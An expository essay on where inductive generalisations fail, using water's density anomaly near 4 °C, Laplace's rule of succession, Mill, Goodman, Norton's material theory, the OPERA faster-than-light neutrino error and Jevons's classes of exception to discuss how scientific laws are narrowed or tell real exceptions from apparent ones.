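# Where inductive generalisations fail: exceptions, limiting conditions and the narrowing of laws

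## What an inductive generalisation claims about cases nobody has examined

An inductive generalisation is a claim about every member of a class, reached by examining only some of them. Chemists hold that gold does not tarnish and physicists hold that every electron carries the same charge, though nobody has examined all the gold or all the electrons. Science contains many such claims, and some turn out to have exceptions. A law that held for every sample in the laboratory can break down in a new material or at a temperature nobody had tried. Scientists have responded to such failures by narrowing the law, splitting it into separate laws for separate groups of things, or replacing it with a better one.

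### The logical form

Logicians write a generalisation as "for all x, if Fx then Gx", or in symbols:

∀x (Fx → Gx)

Here x stands for any object, F for the property that defines the class, and G for the property the law attributes to its members. In the law about gold, F is the property of being a piece of gold and G is the property of not tarnishing.

The evidence for a generalisation that all Fs are G is a finite list of observed objects that are both F and G, with no observed object that is F and not G. Inferring the generalisation from this list is called enumerative induction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* adds two requirements, that there be enough evidence and that it be varied. Even when an investigator meets both, every entry on the list can be true and the generalisation false, because it also covers objects nobody has examined. Philosophers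 call such an inference ampliative, meaning that the conclusion contains more than the premises do. A valid deduction is never ampliative, which is why true premises guarantee its conclusion and why nobody can derive a law of nature from a list of observations by deduction alone.

A single object that is F but not G makes the formula false, however many favourable cases there are. Because an object that is not F cannot make it false, people often argue about whether an alleged exception belongs to the class.

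Extension means applying a generalisation to cases outside the examined range. The examined range covers the kinds of thing that investigators have tested and the values of each condition (temperature, pressure, purity and so on) in those tests. It has several dimensions, so a new case can be well inside it on one and far outside it on another. A chemist who has watched a thousand gold rings in ordinary air has examined many cases, but only within a narrow range.

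Norton (2002), in *A Survey of Inductive Generalization*, defends enumerative induction against its poor reputation by pointing out how much knowledge depends on it. People knew that green plants need light before anyone understood chlorophyll, and that salting preserves food before anyone knew about the micro-organisms that salt destroys. But he objects that the form of the inference doesn't show how strong it is, since one instance sometimes settles a matter and a great many sometimes settle very little.

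### Counting every case

An investigator can check every member of a small, closed class. Older logic books call this perfect induction. Norton takes his example from the nineteenth-century logician W. S. Jevons. An astronomer checks each known planet, finds that it orbits the sun from west to east, and concludes that all known planets do. This argument is a valid deduction, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true and no later discovery can overturn it.

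It has this safety only because of the word "known". Without that word, the conclusion would cover every planet of the sun, including any that astronomers have yet to find, and the same observations would give only what the logic books call imperfect induction. Jevons warned that imperfect induction never yields a certain conclusion. He thought the complete count was still worth making, since a general statement puts scattered knowledge into a usable form. John Stuart Mill was stricter and would not call a complete count induction at all, because for him induction had to run from known facts to unknown ones. Mill's usage is more convenient here, since a complete count leaves no unexamined cases to which the conclusion could wrongly be extended.

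The word "generalisation" covers two acts. An investigator may notice what several proved cases have in common and state it more briefly than the separate reports did. This takes work and may reveal a likeness nobody had seen, but the statement is only equivalent to the facts already known. Or the investigator may use imagination and inference to extend the general idea to cases nobody has observed. The result is a hypothesis to verify or a question for experiment, and strictly it is not yet a discovery. Scientists still accept many such extensions with great confidence, although nobody has verified the law of gravity, or any other law of nature, in every case. It is reasonable to rely more on a law the wider its reach and the fewer its exceptions.

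The same sentence can often either summarise the cases someone has examined or predict what will happen in cases nobody has examined. "Liquids expand when heated" could summarise tests on twenty liquids or make a prediction about all liquids, and a reader without the laboratory notes cannot tell which.

### Water between 0 and 4 °C

"All bodies expand when heated" is a good law to test because the measurements are very precise. Its logical form is "for all x, if x is a body and x is heated, then x expands." Heating a body doesn't change its mass, so a body that expands becomes less dense, and a table of a substance's densities at rising temperatures shows whether the law holds for that substance.

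Mercury fits the generalisation that liquids become less dense as they warm. *Recommended Reference Materials for Realization of Physicochemical Properties* (Brown and Lane, 1976), a compilation for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, gives its density as 13,644.59 kg per cubic metre at −20 °C and 12,873.7 at 300 °C. The density falls at every step between, by roughly 2.4 or 2.5 kg per cubic metre for each degree. The density of cyclohexane, a hydrocarbon in the same compilation, falls from 778.58 kg per cubic metre at 20 °C to 749.96 at 50 °C.

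Suppose that an investigator has measured these two liquids, and water only from 10 to 40 °C. Everything on the list has expanded, and the investigator states the law for all bodies at all temperatures. The table gives Brown and Lane's densities for pure, air-free water at one atmosphere and shows where each temperature falls in this imagined inquiry.

| Temperature (°C) | Density of water (kg/m³) | Place in the example |
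|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999.8426 | Exception: warming makes water denser |
| 2 | 999.9429 | Exception |
| 4 | 999.9750 | Edge: water is at its densest |
| 8 | 999.8509 | Outside the examined range, but the law holds |
| 10 | 999.7021 | Examined range begins |
| 20 | 998.2063 | Inside the examined range |
| 40 | 992.2204 | Examined range ends |

Water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C, so the law is false as stated. In the philosophy of laws, the temperature near 4 °C is called a limiting condition, a value of some circumstance beyond which a law stops holding. The investigator's evidence stopped at 10 °C, about six degrees higher. The limit of the evidence and the limit of the law are easy to confuse, but they need not coincide. The investigator would have been right to extend the law beyond the evidence down to about 4 °C, and wrong to extend it further.

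The exception is small. A kilogram of water shrinks by about 0.13 cubic centimetres when warmed from 0 to 4 °C, and expands by nearly 1.8 when warmed from 4 to 20 °C. But the contraction is much too large to be a measurement error. The rise in density is more than forty times the effect of dissolved air near these temperatures, which Brown and Lane put at about 0.003 kg per cubic metre. The later values in eCampusOntario's *Appendix F*, from a 2019 handbook, differ from Brown and Lane's by at most about 0.005 kg per cubic metre between 0 and 40 °C.

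Water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C, but coarse measurement would miss this. Water is less dense at 10 °C than at 0 °C, so an investigator who took a reading every ten degrees from 0 °C would find expansion at every step and would count 0 °C as part of the examined range. That range covers the values somebody has tested and, at most, the gaps between them that are too small to hide a reversal. How small a gap must be depends on the substance, and the investigator may not know this beforehand.

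Stating the law in words, as "water expands when heated", also leaves out evidence of where it might fail. Warming water by one degree lowers its density by 0.38 kg per cubic metre near 40 °C, 0.30 near 30 °C, 0.20 near 20 °C and only 0.08 near 10 °C. Anyone who plotted these four numbers would see them heading for zero a few degrees above freezing, and would have reason to distrust the law there before taking any readings in that range. The verbal law is true at all four temperatures but doesn't show this trend. Not every limit can be foreseen in this way, but an investigator has a better chance of foreseeing one with a measured quantity than with a yes-or-no property.

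People who depend on such figures record the range over which they are valid. The usual density standard for liquid water, for example, has a stated range. When some of a user's conditions fall outside it, IAPWS, the international association that maintains standard formulas for the properties of water and steam, says the user should generally switch to a broader formula for the whole calculation, because switching partway can cause a jump in the results.

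A generalisation can also fail in places too remote for ordinary surveys to reach. Euclid's geometry assumes that a straight line can join any two points, and Norton argues that our only reason to believe this of physical space is an enormous number of successes with rulers, stretched strings and lines of sight. General relativity has since shown that Euclid's geometry as a whole is only approximately true of space, which no number of everyday measurements would have revealed. Starlight that grazes the sun bends slightly, and half the bending occurs because space there departs from Euclid's geometry.

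### Hume's problem, and a narrower question

David Hume raised a more radical doubt in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Anyone who reasons from observed cases to new ones assumes that nature is uniform, so that similar objects in similar circumstances will keep producing similar effects. Logic cannot prove this, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because inferring that nature will be uniform from its past uniformity is itself reasoning from observed cases to new ones, so every attempted justification seems circular. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this "problem of induction" took its present form only in the twentieth century. Hume seldom used the word "induction", and C. D. Broad, in a 1926 lecture, described the difficulty as a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic.

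Hume's doubt about induction, if it is sound, applies equally to expecting mercury to expand when heated at 50 °C and expecting water to do so at 2 °C. A working scientist needs to distinguish the two cases, because water at 2 °C contracts when heated. Looking for the limits of a generalisation means accepting that some extensions to unexamined cases are reasonable and trying to find those that are not. The limit, when there is one, is a temperature, a material or a field strength, and scientists can find it by experiment without first refuting Hume.

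Hume's *Treatise* gives rules for judging causes and effects. Under the sixth, when two similar objects produce different effects, the difference must come from something in which the objects differ. Water at 2 °C looks the same as water at 10 °C, but it contracts when warmed slightly, while the warmer water expands. By Hume's rule, some difference between them must account for this, so the exception is a reason to look for that difference.

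### Newton's instructions

Isaac Newton had already given four rules of reasoning, which cover how to hold a general law and how to amend it, in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy* (the *Principia*). Under the third, qualities that do not vary in degree, and that experiments find in every body within reach, are to count as qualities of all bodies. Newton in effect compared the examined ranges of two such generalisations when he judged the case for universal gravitation stronger than the case for the impenetrability of all bodies. His reason was that astronomers had observed the planets and comets gravitating, whereas nobody had tested whether a heavenly body was impenetrable.

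Under Rule IV, propositions gathered by induction are to be regarded as "accurately or very nearly true", despite any contrary hypotheses, until new phenomena either make them more accurate or show them to be liable to exceptions. Newton set out the same procedure in Query 31, one of the numbered questions at the end of *Opticks*. The investigator draws general conclusions from experiments and considers only objections based on experiment or some other certain truth. The conclusion may be stated generally if the phenomena offer no exception, but if later experiments reveal one, the investigator should then state the conclusion "with such Exceptions as occur".

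Under Newton's directions, merely imagining that some liquid might shrink on warming is no objection to the law that all bodies expand when heated. A measurement showing that water at 2 °C shrinks on warming is an objection, and the law should then read "all bodies expand when heated, except water between 0 and about 4 °C". Newton did not say whether a bare list of exceptions is as good as a new condition that explains them, and what remains of a law depends a good deal on how it is repaired.

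Historians disagree about how much confidence the amended law should keep. Alan Shapiro reads the passage Newton added to Query 31 in 1717 as Newton's first public admission that natural philosophy reaches only high probability. Walsh (2017), in *Newton*, argues that the passage concerns scope, and that an exception makes a law true of fewer things but no less certain of those. She draws on the only explicit use of Rule IV in the *Principia*, where Newton extends gravity from the earth's moon to the planets and the moons of Jupiter and Saturn. She also draws on a draft in which he recommends correcting an inaccurate proposition by wider and more exact observation and, if that proves impossible, "de-generalising" it.

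Walsh seems right about what Newton tells the reader to change. The wording in both books is about the statement of the law, and the draft is hard to read any other way. But Newton also concedes in Query 31 that induction is "no Demonstration", and adds that the argument is stronger the more general the induction is, which suggests he thought support came in degrees. Biener, in *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi*, likewise reads the rules as justifying only fallible inferences from limited phenomena to universal causes.

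The dispute affects when an investigator should rely on the law. Suppose the investigator has added the exception for water and turns to a liquid that nobody has measured near its freezing point. Having just learned that a liquid can contract on warming near its freezing point, the investigator would be wise to measure this one there before relying on the law. That caution is hard to reconcile with the view that an exception changes only the law's scope, because on that view the law covers this liquid as firmly as it did before.

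## What justifies extending a law beyond the cases observed

An investigator about to warm an unfamiliar liquid near its freezing point must decide how far to rely on measurements of other liquids at other temperatures. Some philosophers base the justification for extending a law on the number of favourable cases. Others base it on the causes behind the law, the terms that express it, or particular facts about its subject matter. Water is a test case for all four answers. Someone who has measured it only from 10 to 40 °C, and assumes that it also expands on warming at lower temperatures, will be right at 8 °C but wrong at 2 °C, where it contracts. A good account of extension should explain why the two cases differ, or at least show how the investigator could have suspected that they do.

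### Counting instances

Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician of the late eighteenth century, worked out how much a run of successes should raise our confidence in the next one. His formula, the rule of succession, assumes that each case obeys the law with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally probable before any evidence is seen.

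For a given value of p, the probability that n cases all obey is pⁿ. After n successes, the probability density of p is therefore proportional to pⁿ. The area under pⁿ between 0 and 1 is 1/(n+1), so the density itself is (n+1)pⁿ. The probability that the next case obeys is the average of p under that density:

∫₀¹ p · (n+1)pⁿ dp = (n+1)/(n+2)

To find the probability that the next m cases all obey, average pᵐ instead:

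∫₀¹ pᵐ · (n+1)pⁿ dp = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

After 100 favourable cases, the probability that the next case will fit the law is 101/102, or about 0.99. The probability that the next 100 will all fit it is only 101/201, or about 0.50. This probability falls towards zero as the number of further cases grows without limit, so on this calculation a law about an infinite class has zero probability after any finite number of favourable cases. Scientists who trust such laws must be relying on more than the number of favourable cases.

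Edge cases also break the assumption that every case has the same chance. With 100 readings of expanding water between 10 and 40 °C, the formula gives 0.99 for the next reading whether the water is at 25 °C or at 2 °C, because temperature appears nowhere in it. The investigator could add a probability q that the new kind of case shares the old chance p, and a probability r that it will obey if it does not. The answer becomes:

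q(n+1)/(n+2) + (1 − q)r

With q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, a hundred readings give 0.794 and ten thousand give 0.800. Further readings cannot raise the result above 0.800. It now depends on q, which more readings between 10 and 40 °C do not help to determine.

The starting assumption about p can also be challenged. Norton (2014), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, objects to using probabilities to represent a complete lack of evidence. Suppose that exactly one of a hundred outcomes will occur and nobody has evidence about any of them. If we give each a probability of about 0.01, we become 99 per cent sure that any particular one won't occur, without any evidence. Norton accepts probabilities where some fact supports them, such as random sampling from a population. A random sample of warmings between 0 and 40 °C would include cold water in roughly the right proportion, but a notebook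 that starts at 10 °C is not a random sample of that range.

### Knowing the causes

In *A System of Logic*, Mill calls a regularity an "empirical law" if observation has established it but scientists hesitate to rely on it in cases very different from those observed, because they see no reason why it should hold. He presumes that it follows from deeper laws, though nobody has yet shown how. His examples include the local patterns of the tides and the apparent exceptions to the rule that bodies expand when heated.

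Most such regularities, Mill argues, depend both on the laws of the causes at work and on how those causes are combined, or their "collocation". Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from the sun's attraction together with each planet's initial motion. A different proportion between the two would have produced different orbits under the same laws of force. But no law fixes how causes are distributed through the universe. Until we trace an empirical law to its causes, we cannot tell whether it depends on a collocation, or on which one. If the law holds within the observed limits, any collocation it needs exists there, but may not exist elsewhere. Mill concludes that we can accept an empirical law only within the limits of time, place and circumstance in which we have observed it to hold. For example, coal beds on earth rest on certain kinds of strata, but if the moon had coal, we could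 not assume the same there.

Observing the same effect many times does not remove a law from this class. In Mill's method of agreement, an investigator collects cases in which the effect occurs and lists the circumstances common to them all. The list may include the cause, its other effects, and anything that happened to be present every time. To pick out the cause, the investigator needs either the method of difference, which compares two cases alike in every circumstance but one, or a deduction from laws already known.

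Once we know the causes behind a law, we can extend it to wherever those causes operate. We can say that day and night alternate on every body in the solar system except the sun, because we know that the sun's light and a body's rotation cause the alternation. Without that knowledge, Mill says, we could not extend the claim beyond the orbits of the earth and moon.

Mill allows even an unexplained law to be extended a short way past the evidence, to what he calls adjacent cases. Five thousand years of sunrises, to take his round figure, justify near-certainty about tomorrow, because a cause too weak to notice in all that time would hardly overwhelm the sun or stop the earth's rotation in a day. They do not justify near-certainty about a day twenty thousand years away, because by then a slow cause could have built up or an unknown body could have arrived. The rule of succession gives about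 one chance in five that the sun will rise every day for the next twenty thousand years, but it would give the same figure for any repeated event with a record of that length. Mill's judgement depends on the kind of causes involved. A bedridden man who lived within earshot of Niagara but had never seen the falls might expect the sound to last for ever. Someone who knew that the water was wearing away a barrier of rock could calculate roughly when it would stop.

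Warming has two opposing effects on the volume of water near 4 °C. The molecules move about more, which pushes them apart, but an open, ice-like arrangement among them also breaks down, which lets them pack more closely. The first effect is larger above about 4 °C, and the second is larger below it. Expansion on warming is therefore the sort of law Mill had in mind, one that holds only while its causes stand in a certain proportion. However, his idea of adjacency gives little help to an investigator who does not know these causes. Both 8 °C and 2 °C are close to 10 °C on the thermometer, and the investigator who has seen water expand on warming at 10 °C cannot tell from closeness alone that the law holds at 8 °C but fails at 2 °C.

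### Choosing the predicates

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same observations can support conflicting laws, depending on the terms we use to describe them. He invented the word "grue" to make the point. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue.

1. Every F that is G supports the generalisation that all Fs are G, whatever F and G stand for.
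2. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far, which is to say before T, has been green.
3. By definition, every one of those emeralds has also been grue.
4. By premise 1, then, the observations support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".
5. For an emerald that nobody examines until after T, the first of these laws predicts blue and the second predicts green.
6. The same evidence therefore gives equal support to incompatible predictions. With another colour in place of blue in the definition, it would support that colour too.

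No one disputes premise 2, and steps 3 and 5 follow from the definition, so the fault must be in premise 1. Only some properties generalise from examined cases, and the form "some, therefore all" does not show which.

Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. He defined "bleen" as applying to things that are blue if examined before T and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before T, and bleen otherwise", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman instead preferred predicates with a longer record of use in past generalisations.

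That preference works for emeralds but is a poor guide at the edge of an examined range. "Water expands when warmed" has a long record of use. The true statement, "Water expands when warmed above 4 °C and contracts when warmed below it", has the same two-part form as a law about grue, and readings from 10 to 40 °C fit both statements equally well.

W. V. Quine proposed instead that "green" names a natural kind, a division found in nature, and that "grue" does not. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, replies that we have no general account of natural kinds, and that in practice scientists identify them from the central terms of their current theories. If so, those theories justify the induction. Norton also notes elsewhere that emeralds are a poor example, because gemmologists give the name only to beryl that impurities have coloured green. He therefore counts "all emeralds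 are green" as true by definition.

### Background facts

Chemists will state the melting point of an element after measuring a few samples, or even one, but they can infer little about other waxes from a single sample of wax. The inference from "some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C" to "all samples of bismuth do" nevertheless has the same form as the inference from "some samples of wax melt at 91 °C" to "all samples of wax do". After one sample of each, the rule of succession also gives the same probability, two-thirds, that the next sample will melt at the same temperature as the first. Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

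Norton explains this case by a fact of chemistry. Samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a common name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. In his material theory of induction, such facts justify inductive inferences, and no rule justifies them in every subject. He argues that an inductive conclusion always rules out some possibilities that the evidence leaves open, so we can always imagine circumstances in which the inference would mislead us. Whether our actual circumstances are favourable is a matter of fact. No single fact covers every case, because "nature is uniform" is false if taken strictly and otherwise too vague to use.

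An extension therefore fails where its background fact doesn't hold. Sulphur is an element, but it has several solid forms with different melting points, so we can't determine the melting point of sulphur from one sample. Norton's word "generally" allows for such exceptions, and a chemist who knows about these forms knows which elements to check.

Marie Curie's work on radium shows that the justification for extending a law may cover only a narrow range of properties. After several thousand crystallisations she had about a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, and from this sample she announced that radium chloride forms crystals just like those of barium chloride. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) traces her confidence to the work of earlier crystallographers. Under Haüy's principle, each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. The principle does not cover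 a sample's weight or, strictly, its shape. Common salt normally crystallises in cubes but can form octahedra when urea is present. A generalisation from one salt crystal to others can therefore cover its membership of the cubic system, one of seven families that crystallographers define by the axes of the crystal, but not its shape. Even generalisations about crystal system have exceptions, because some substances form crystals of more than one type.

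A background fact can also pick out one continuation of a series from infinitely many. Galileo held that a falling body covers distances in the ratio 1, 3, 5, 7 in successive equal times. The next number could be 9, if the series is the odd numbers, or 11, if it is 1 followed by the odd primes. Norton settles the choice with Galileo's remark that the ratios are the same for any unit of time. If the odd numbers continue, doubling the unit makes the distances 1+3, 5+7 and 9+11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1, 3, 5. The only laws with this property make the total distance proportional to some power p of the time, so the distance covered in the t-th interval is proportional to tᵖ − (t−1)ᵖ. The second distance is three times the first, so 2ᵖ − 1 = 3 and p = 2, which makes the next number 9.

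Galileo's law fails in air or water because falling there has a natural unit of time. A body falling through a resisting medium approaches a limiting speed, and how quickly it does so sets that unit. The ratios between the distances it falls in successive equal intervals therefore change with the length of interval chosen.

The same data points may justify different extrapolations, depending on what they measure. In *Applications of small-e empiricism*, Norton (2026) would start with a straight line for the pressure and density of a gas over a small range, and with sines and cosines for a tide. For water, an investigator can rely on the fact that a liquid's density changes smoothly with temperature. Readings from 40 down to 10 °C point to a reversal a few degrees above freezing, so smoothness gives grounds for extending the law to 8 °C and for doubting it at 2 °C. Smoothness fails at the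 freezing point, where the density drops abruptly by about 8 per cent as water turns to ice, so the curve cannot be extended past that point.

Of the four answers, this one handles the case of water best, though critics deny that facts settle everything. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton's 2003 paper, argues that the main disputes between theories of induction concern its proper standards and aims. Two people who agree on every fact about water may indeed still differ over how much risk of error to accept, but they need those facts to find out where the risk lies. Peden (2021) reports in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* that Richard Dawid has argued that some inductions seem reasonable even though no local fact supports them. Dawid's case adapts one of Norton's own thought experiments and is very different from an induction about melting points.

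### Does the justification ever end?

A background fact justifies extending a law only if it is true, and nobody could learn that samples of elements are uniform without making an induction. That induction needs its own background fact, and so on without end. John Worrall and Tom Kelly both raised this objection in 2010. Kelly asked what could have justified the first induction. Before it, people knew only particular observations and what follows from them by deduction, and none of that could justify a generalisation.

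Norton suggested in 2003 that the regress might end in brute facts of experience. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he dismisses this as inconsequential speculation and proposes instead that an investigator who lacks the necessary background fact may adopt it as a hypothesis. Conclusions drawn with its help are then held provisionally until independent evidence supports the hypothesis. Norton calls this an inductive debt in his 2025 chapter "The Material Theory of Induction", which shares its title with his earlier book. If no such evidence can be found, scientists must give up the hypothesis and everything that depends on it.

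His example is the search for the chemical elements. Aristotle supposed that compounds inherit their properties from their elements, and he derived fire, air, water and earth from the pairs hot and cold, moist and dry. Chemists relied on this assumption for some two thousand years without justifying it. By the middle of the nineteenth century, students were learning from textbooks that compounds do not resemble their elements.

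The hypothesis that replaced it was that elements persist unchanged through chemical processes. Antoine Lavoisier heated mercury in air until it formed a red powder, then heated the powder more strongly and got back mercury and a gas, oxygen. Assuming that elements persist, he could infer from many such experiments which substances were elements. The resulting list of elements, compounds and reactions in turn implies that the elements are the substances that persist. Norton compares these two sets of inferences to the sides of an arch, each holding up the other.

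This looks circular, and Norton agrees that it is, but he holds that circularity is harmful only if it produces a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a fortune-teller who consults a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable. This circularity is harmful because any method could be used to justify itself in the same way. Lavoisier's inferences, by contrast, depended on laboratory results that could have gone against him.

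The results mattered more than the comparison with an arch suggests, because mutual support alone would not have decided between Lavoisier and Joseph Priestley, the chief defender of the older chemistry. Priestley also relied on persistence, but he took the metal to be the compound and thought that it gave off an element, phlogiston, when it turned to powder. Lavoisier prevailed because he could isolate oxygen, while Priestley could not isolate pure phlogiston, and because the powder lost exactly the weight that the gas gained.

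Norton's reply answers Kelly's question about how induction could begin, since a hypothesis needs no prior support, but it does not guarantee that anyone will later find support for the hypothesis. Lavoisier saw this danger and defined an element as the last point that chemical analysis could reach, warning that better methods might split some of the substances on his list. He could not extract sodium or potassium from their compounds, but Humphry Davy did so with an electric current in 1807. Lavoisier was less careful about heat. He added a heat substance, caloric, to his list of simple substances to explain why bodies expand when heated, and later physicists abandoned caloric.

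Norton thinks his account also dissolves Hume's problem, because it has no universal rule of induction to justify. In the epilogue to the 2021 book, he falls back on the claim that his theory is no worse off than its rivals if the regress does go on for ever. That is true, but it would not reassure anyone who wanted a guarantee.

### Varied evidence

Repeating a measurement under the same conditions reveals mistakes and averages out random error, but it cannot show whether the result depends on a condition that never changed. Water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. A thousand warmings between 10 and 40 °C will miss this, but forty warmings of one degree each, from 0 to 40 °C, will show it in the first four. In the formula with q, repetition brings the fraction (n+1)/(n+2) closer to 1, while evidence from new kinds of case bears on q itself. Mill's method of agreement also favours varied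 conditions, since each change shortens the list of circumstances that all the cases share.

In a lecture on the conservation of energy in the winter of 1862–63, Hermann Helmholtz drew on cases as varied as falling weights, springs, gunpowder, steam engines, melting ice, fermentation and batteries. In each case he found that when one force lost its capacity to do work, another gained it. Observing more pendulums would have given him no evidence about batteries. Norton adds that support for the law has kept growing since, as electrodynamics, relativity and quantum theory each confirmed it within their own subjects.

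Varying the method of measurement also guards against a fault in any one method. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin collected about a dozen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, from which physicists can work out the size of atoms, and they gave roughly the same value. A mistaken assumption in one method would be unlikely to throw the others off by the same amount. As Norton puts it, the agreement would be astonishing if there were no atoms.

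Varying the samples doesn't always help, and we need background facts to tell when it does. Testing bismuth in bars, in pellets and in another city adds almost nothing to what one pure sample shows about its melting point. Waxes vary in composition, so a chemist would learn more about waxes in general from one piece from each of ten sources than from a hundred pieces of the same candle.

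## How to tell a real exception from an apparent one

The more varied the evidence, the more likely an investigator is to find a case that does not fit the law. The exception is only apparent if the case seems to break the law because of an error in the observation, an interfering cause or a mistake about what kind of thing the case is. For instance, mercury seems to shrink on warming when a thermometer is plunged into hot water, because the glass bulb warms and expands first, which briefly gives the mercury more room and often makes its level fall slightly before it rises. A real exception meets all the law's stated conditions and still does not obey it, as with water at 2 °C, which contracts when warmed.

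To tell a real exception from an apparent one, investigators can repeat the observation, look for interference, check that they classified the case correctly, and search for similar cases. Repeating the observation is a weak test unless they change something about the measurement, as a group of physicists learned in 2011.

### A loose cable and the speed of light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles with no charge and almost no mass, and they pass through rock nearly unhindered. These had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would cover that distance in about 2.44 milliseconds. The neutrinos appeared to take about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) less, a difference of about 25 parts in a million.

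Earlier measurements made the claim suspect but could not rule it out. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to two parts in a billion, but their energies were more than a thousand times lower than those in the CERN beam. An experiment at higher energies was not precise enough to detect a difference of 25 parts in a million. A defender of the result could have supposed that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light.

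Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) also had a large sample, using 15,223 neutrino events in the corrected version of their paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*. They found no significant difference between day and night, or between summer and the spring and autumn months, but a constant delay cancels out of these comparisons. In late 2011 CERN sent short, widely spaced bunches of protons so that the team could time neutrinos one by one, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. Giacomelli (2013), in *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity*, points out that the same fault was present during this repeat.

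The team found the fault that December, when it timed the GPS time signal along the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre down to the detector's master clock. The signal took 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. A badly connected cable was letting through too little light, so the clock registered each pulse late and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

Correcting for the fibre alone made the neutrinos seem to arrive more than ten nanoseconds later than light would, which was just as puzzling. Giacomelli, a member of the collaboration, recalls a young colleague hoping aloud that there was no second error. But the master clock's oscillator also ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made some neutrinos seem up to 74 nanoseconds late. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos led light by 6.5 nanoseconds, which is not significant given a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic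 one of about 8.

Independent detectors supported the correction. Cosmic-ray muons travelling almost horizontally pass through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' times jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable, so the fault had lasted through the whole neutrino run. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) adds that ICARUS, a third experiment at Gran Sasso, timed seven neutrinos in October and November 2011 and found their speed compatible with that of light. These seven events were stronger evidence than OPERA's fifteen thousand, which had all been timed through the same bad connection. OPERA then improved its timing system and ran again in May 2012. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) reports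 that the neutrinos' arrival time in that run differed from the time expected at the speed of light by 0.6 nanoseconds, well within the error.

### Interference and misclassification

An accurate observation can be only an apparent exception to a law if another cause is interfering. Jevons gives an example from the early days of the barometer in *The principles of science*. Torricelli and Pascal had explained the column of mercury by the pressure of the air, which can support about 30 inches. Robert Boyle then made mercury stand at 75 inches in a perfectly clean tube. The mercury stood higher because it clung to the clean glass, though some of Boyle's contemporaries proposed new invisible fluids to explain the difference.

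A case can look like an exception because it has been misclassified, as happened with vanadium. By the law of isomorphism, compounds of related elements with corresponding formulas form crystals of the same shape. Vanadium seemed to break this law until Henry Roscoe proved that the "metal" described by the Swedish chemist Berzelius was an oxide, which meant that chemists had been comparing the wrong formulas. Such a reclassification is convincing only when there is evidence for it besides the exception itself. Otherwise anyone could protect any law by declaring that the awkward case belongs to another class.

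Further cases can suggest that an apparently isolated exception is part of a wider pattern. All the planets and moons known to earlier astronomers moved from west to east. Observers then found that the moons of Uranus move the other way, which on its own looked like an oddity. When Neptune's moon was found to do the same, Jevons thought some general disturbance had probably affected the outer edge of the planetary system.

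### Jevons's classes of exception

Jevons lists at least eight classes of exceptional phenomena. He had studied chemistry and worked as an assayer at the Sydney mint before he became known as an economist and logician (*William Stanley Jevons*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

| Class | Jevons's example | What becomes of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary or false | King Charles's belief that a live fish adds no weight to a bucket of water | It stands, because the supposed fact is untrue |
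| Apparent but congruent | Flames rise although all matter is heavy | It stands, because heavier air pushes the flame up |
| Singular | The Pole Star seems to stay still while other stars circle | It stands, and this is a peculiar result of it |
| Divergent | Ten coins all fall heads, four times in 2,048 throws | It stands, because chance produces rare results |
| Accidental | Mercury stands at 75 inches in a clean tube | It stands, but a known kind of cause interferes |
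| Novel and unexplained | A loadstone lifts iron against its weight | It stands, and investigators discover a new force |
| Limiting | Black swans live in Western Australia | It holds for a smaller class |
| Contradictory or real | Muriatic acid contains no oxygen, though Lavoisier thought all acids did | Scientists abandon it |

Jevons's limiting exceptions arise when investigators extend a law that is strictly true of the facts they have examined to facts they have not examined, and the extension proves false. They must then confine the law to the objects of which it is true. The contradiction is partial, because the law still holds for the original cases.

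Jevons calls an exception "real" only if it destroys a law altogether. But if a real exception is any case that meets a law's stated conditions and does not obey it, his limiting exceptions are real too. For example, a black swan is a real exception to the law that all swans are white, because it is a swan and is not white.

Some apparent limits follow from the law itself. When light passes from water into air, the angles i and r that it makes with the perpendicular, in the water and in the air, obey the law of refraction:

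sin r = 1.33 sin i

Beyond an angle of about 49° in the water, the right-hand side is greater than 1. No angle has a sine greater than 1, so no light escapes, and the surface reflects all of it. Jevons says this might look like a limiting exception, but he counts it as congruent because the wave theory of light explains both the refraction and why it suddenly stops.

People can also use the idea of a limit to prop up a false theory. Aristotle's followers explained the rise of water in a pump by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. When Torricelli pointed out that water would rise no more than about 33 feet, they replied that nature abhors a vacuum only up to a point. The Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, then showed that the effect weakens as the surrounding air pressure falls, and disappears when there is no pressure. The limit would therefore be about 33 feet at sea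 level but lower on a mountain.

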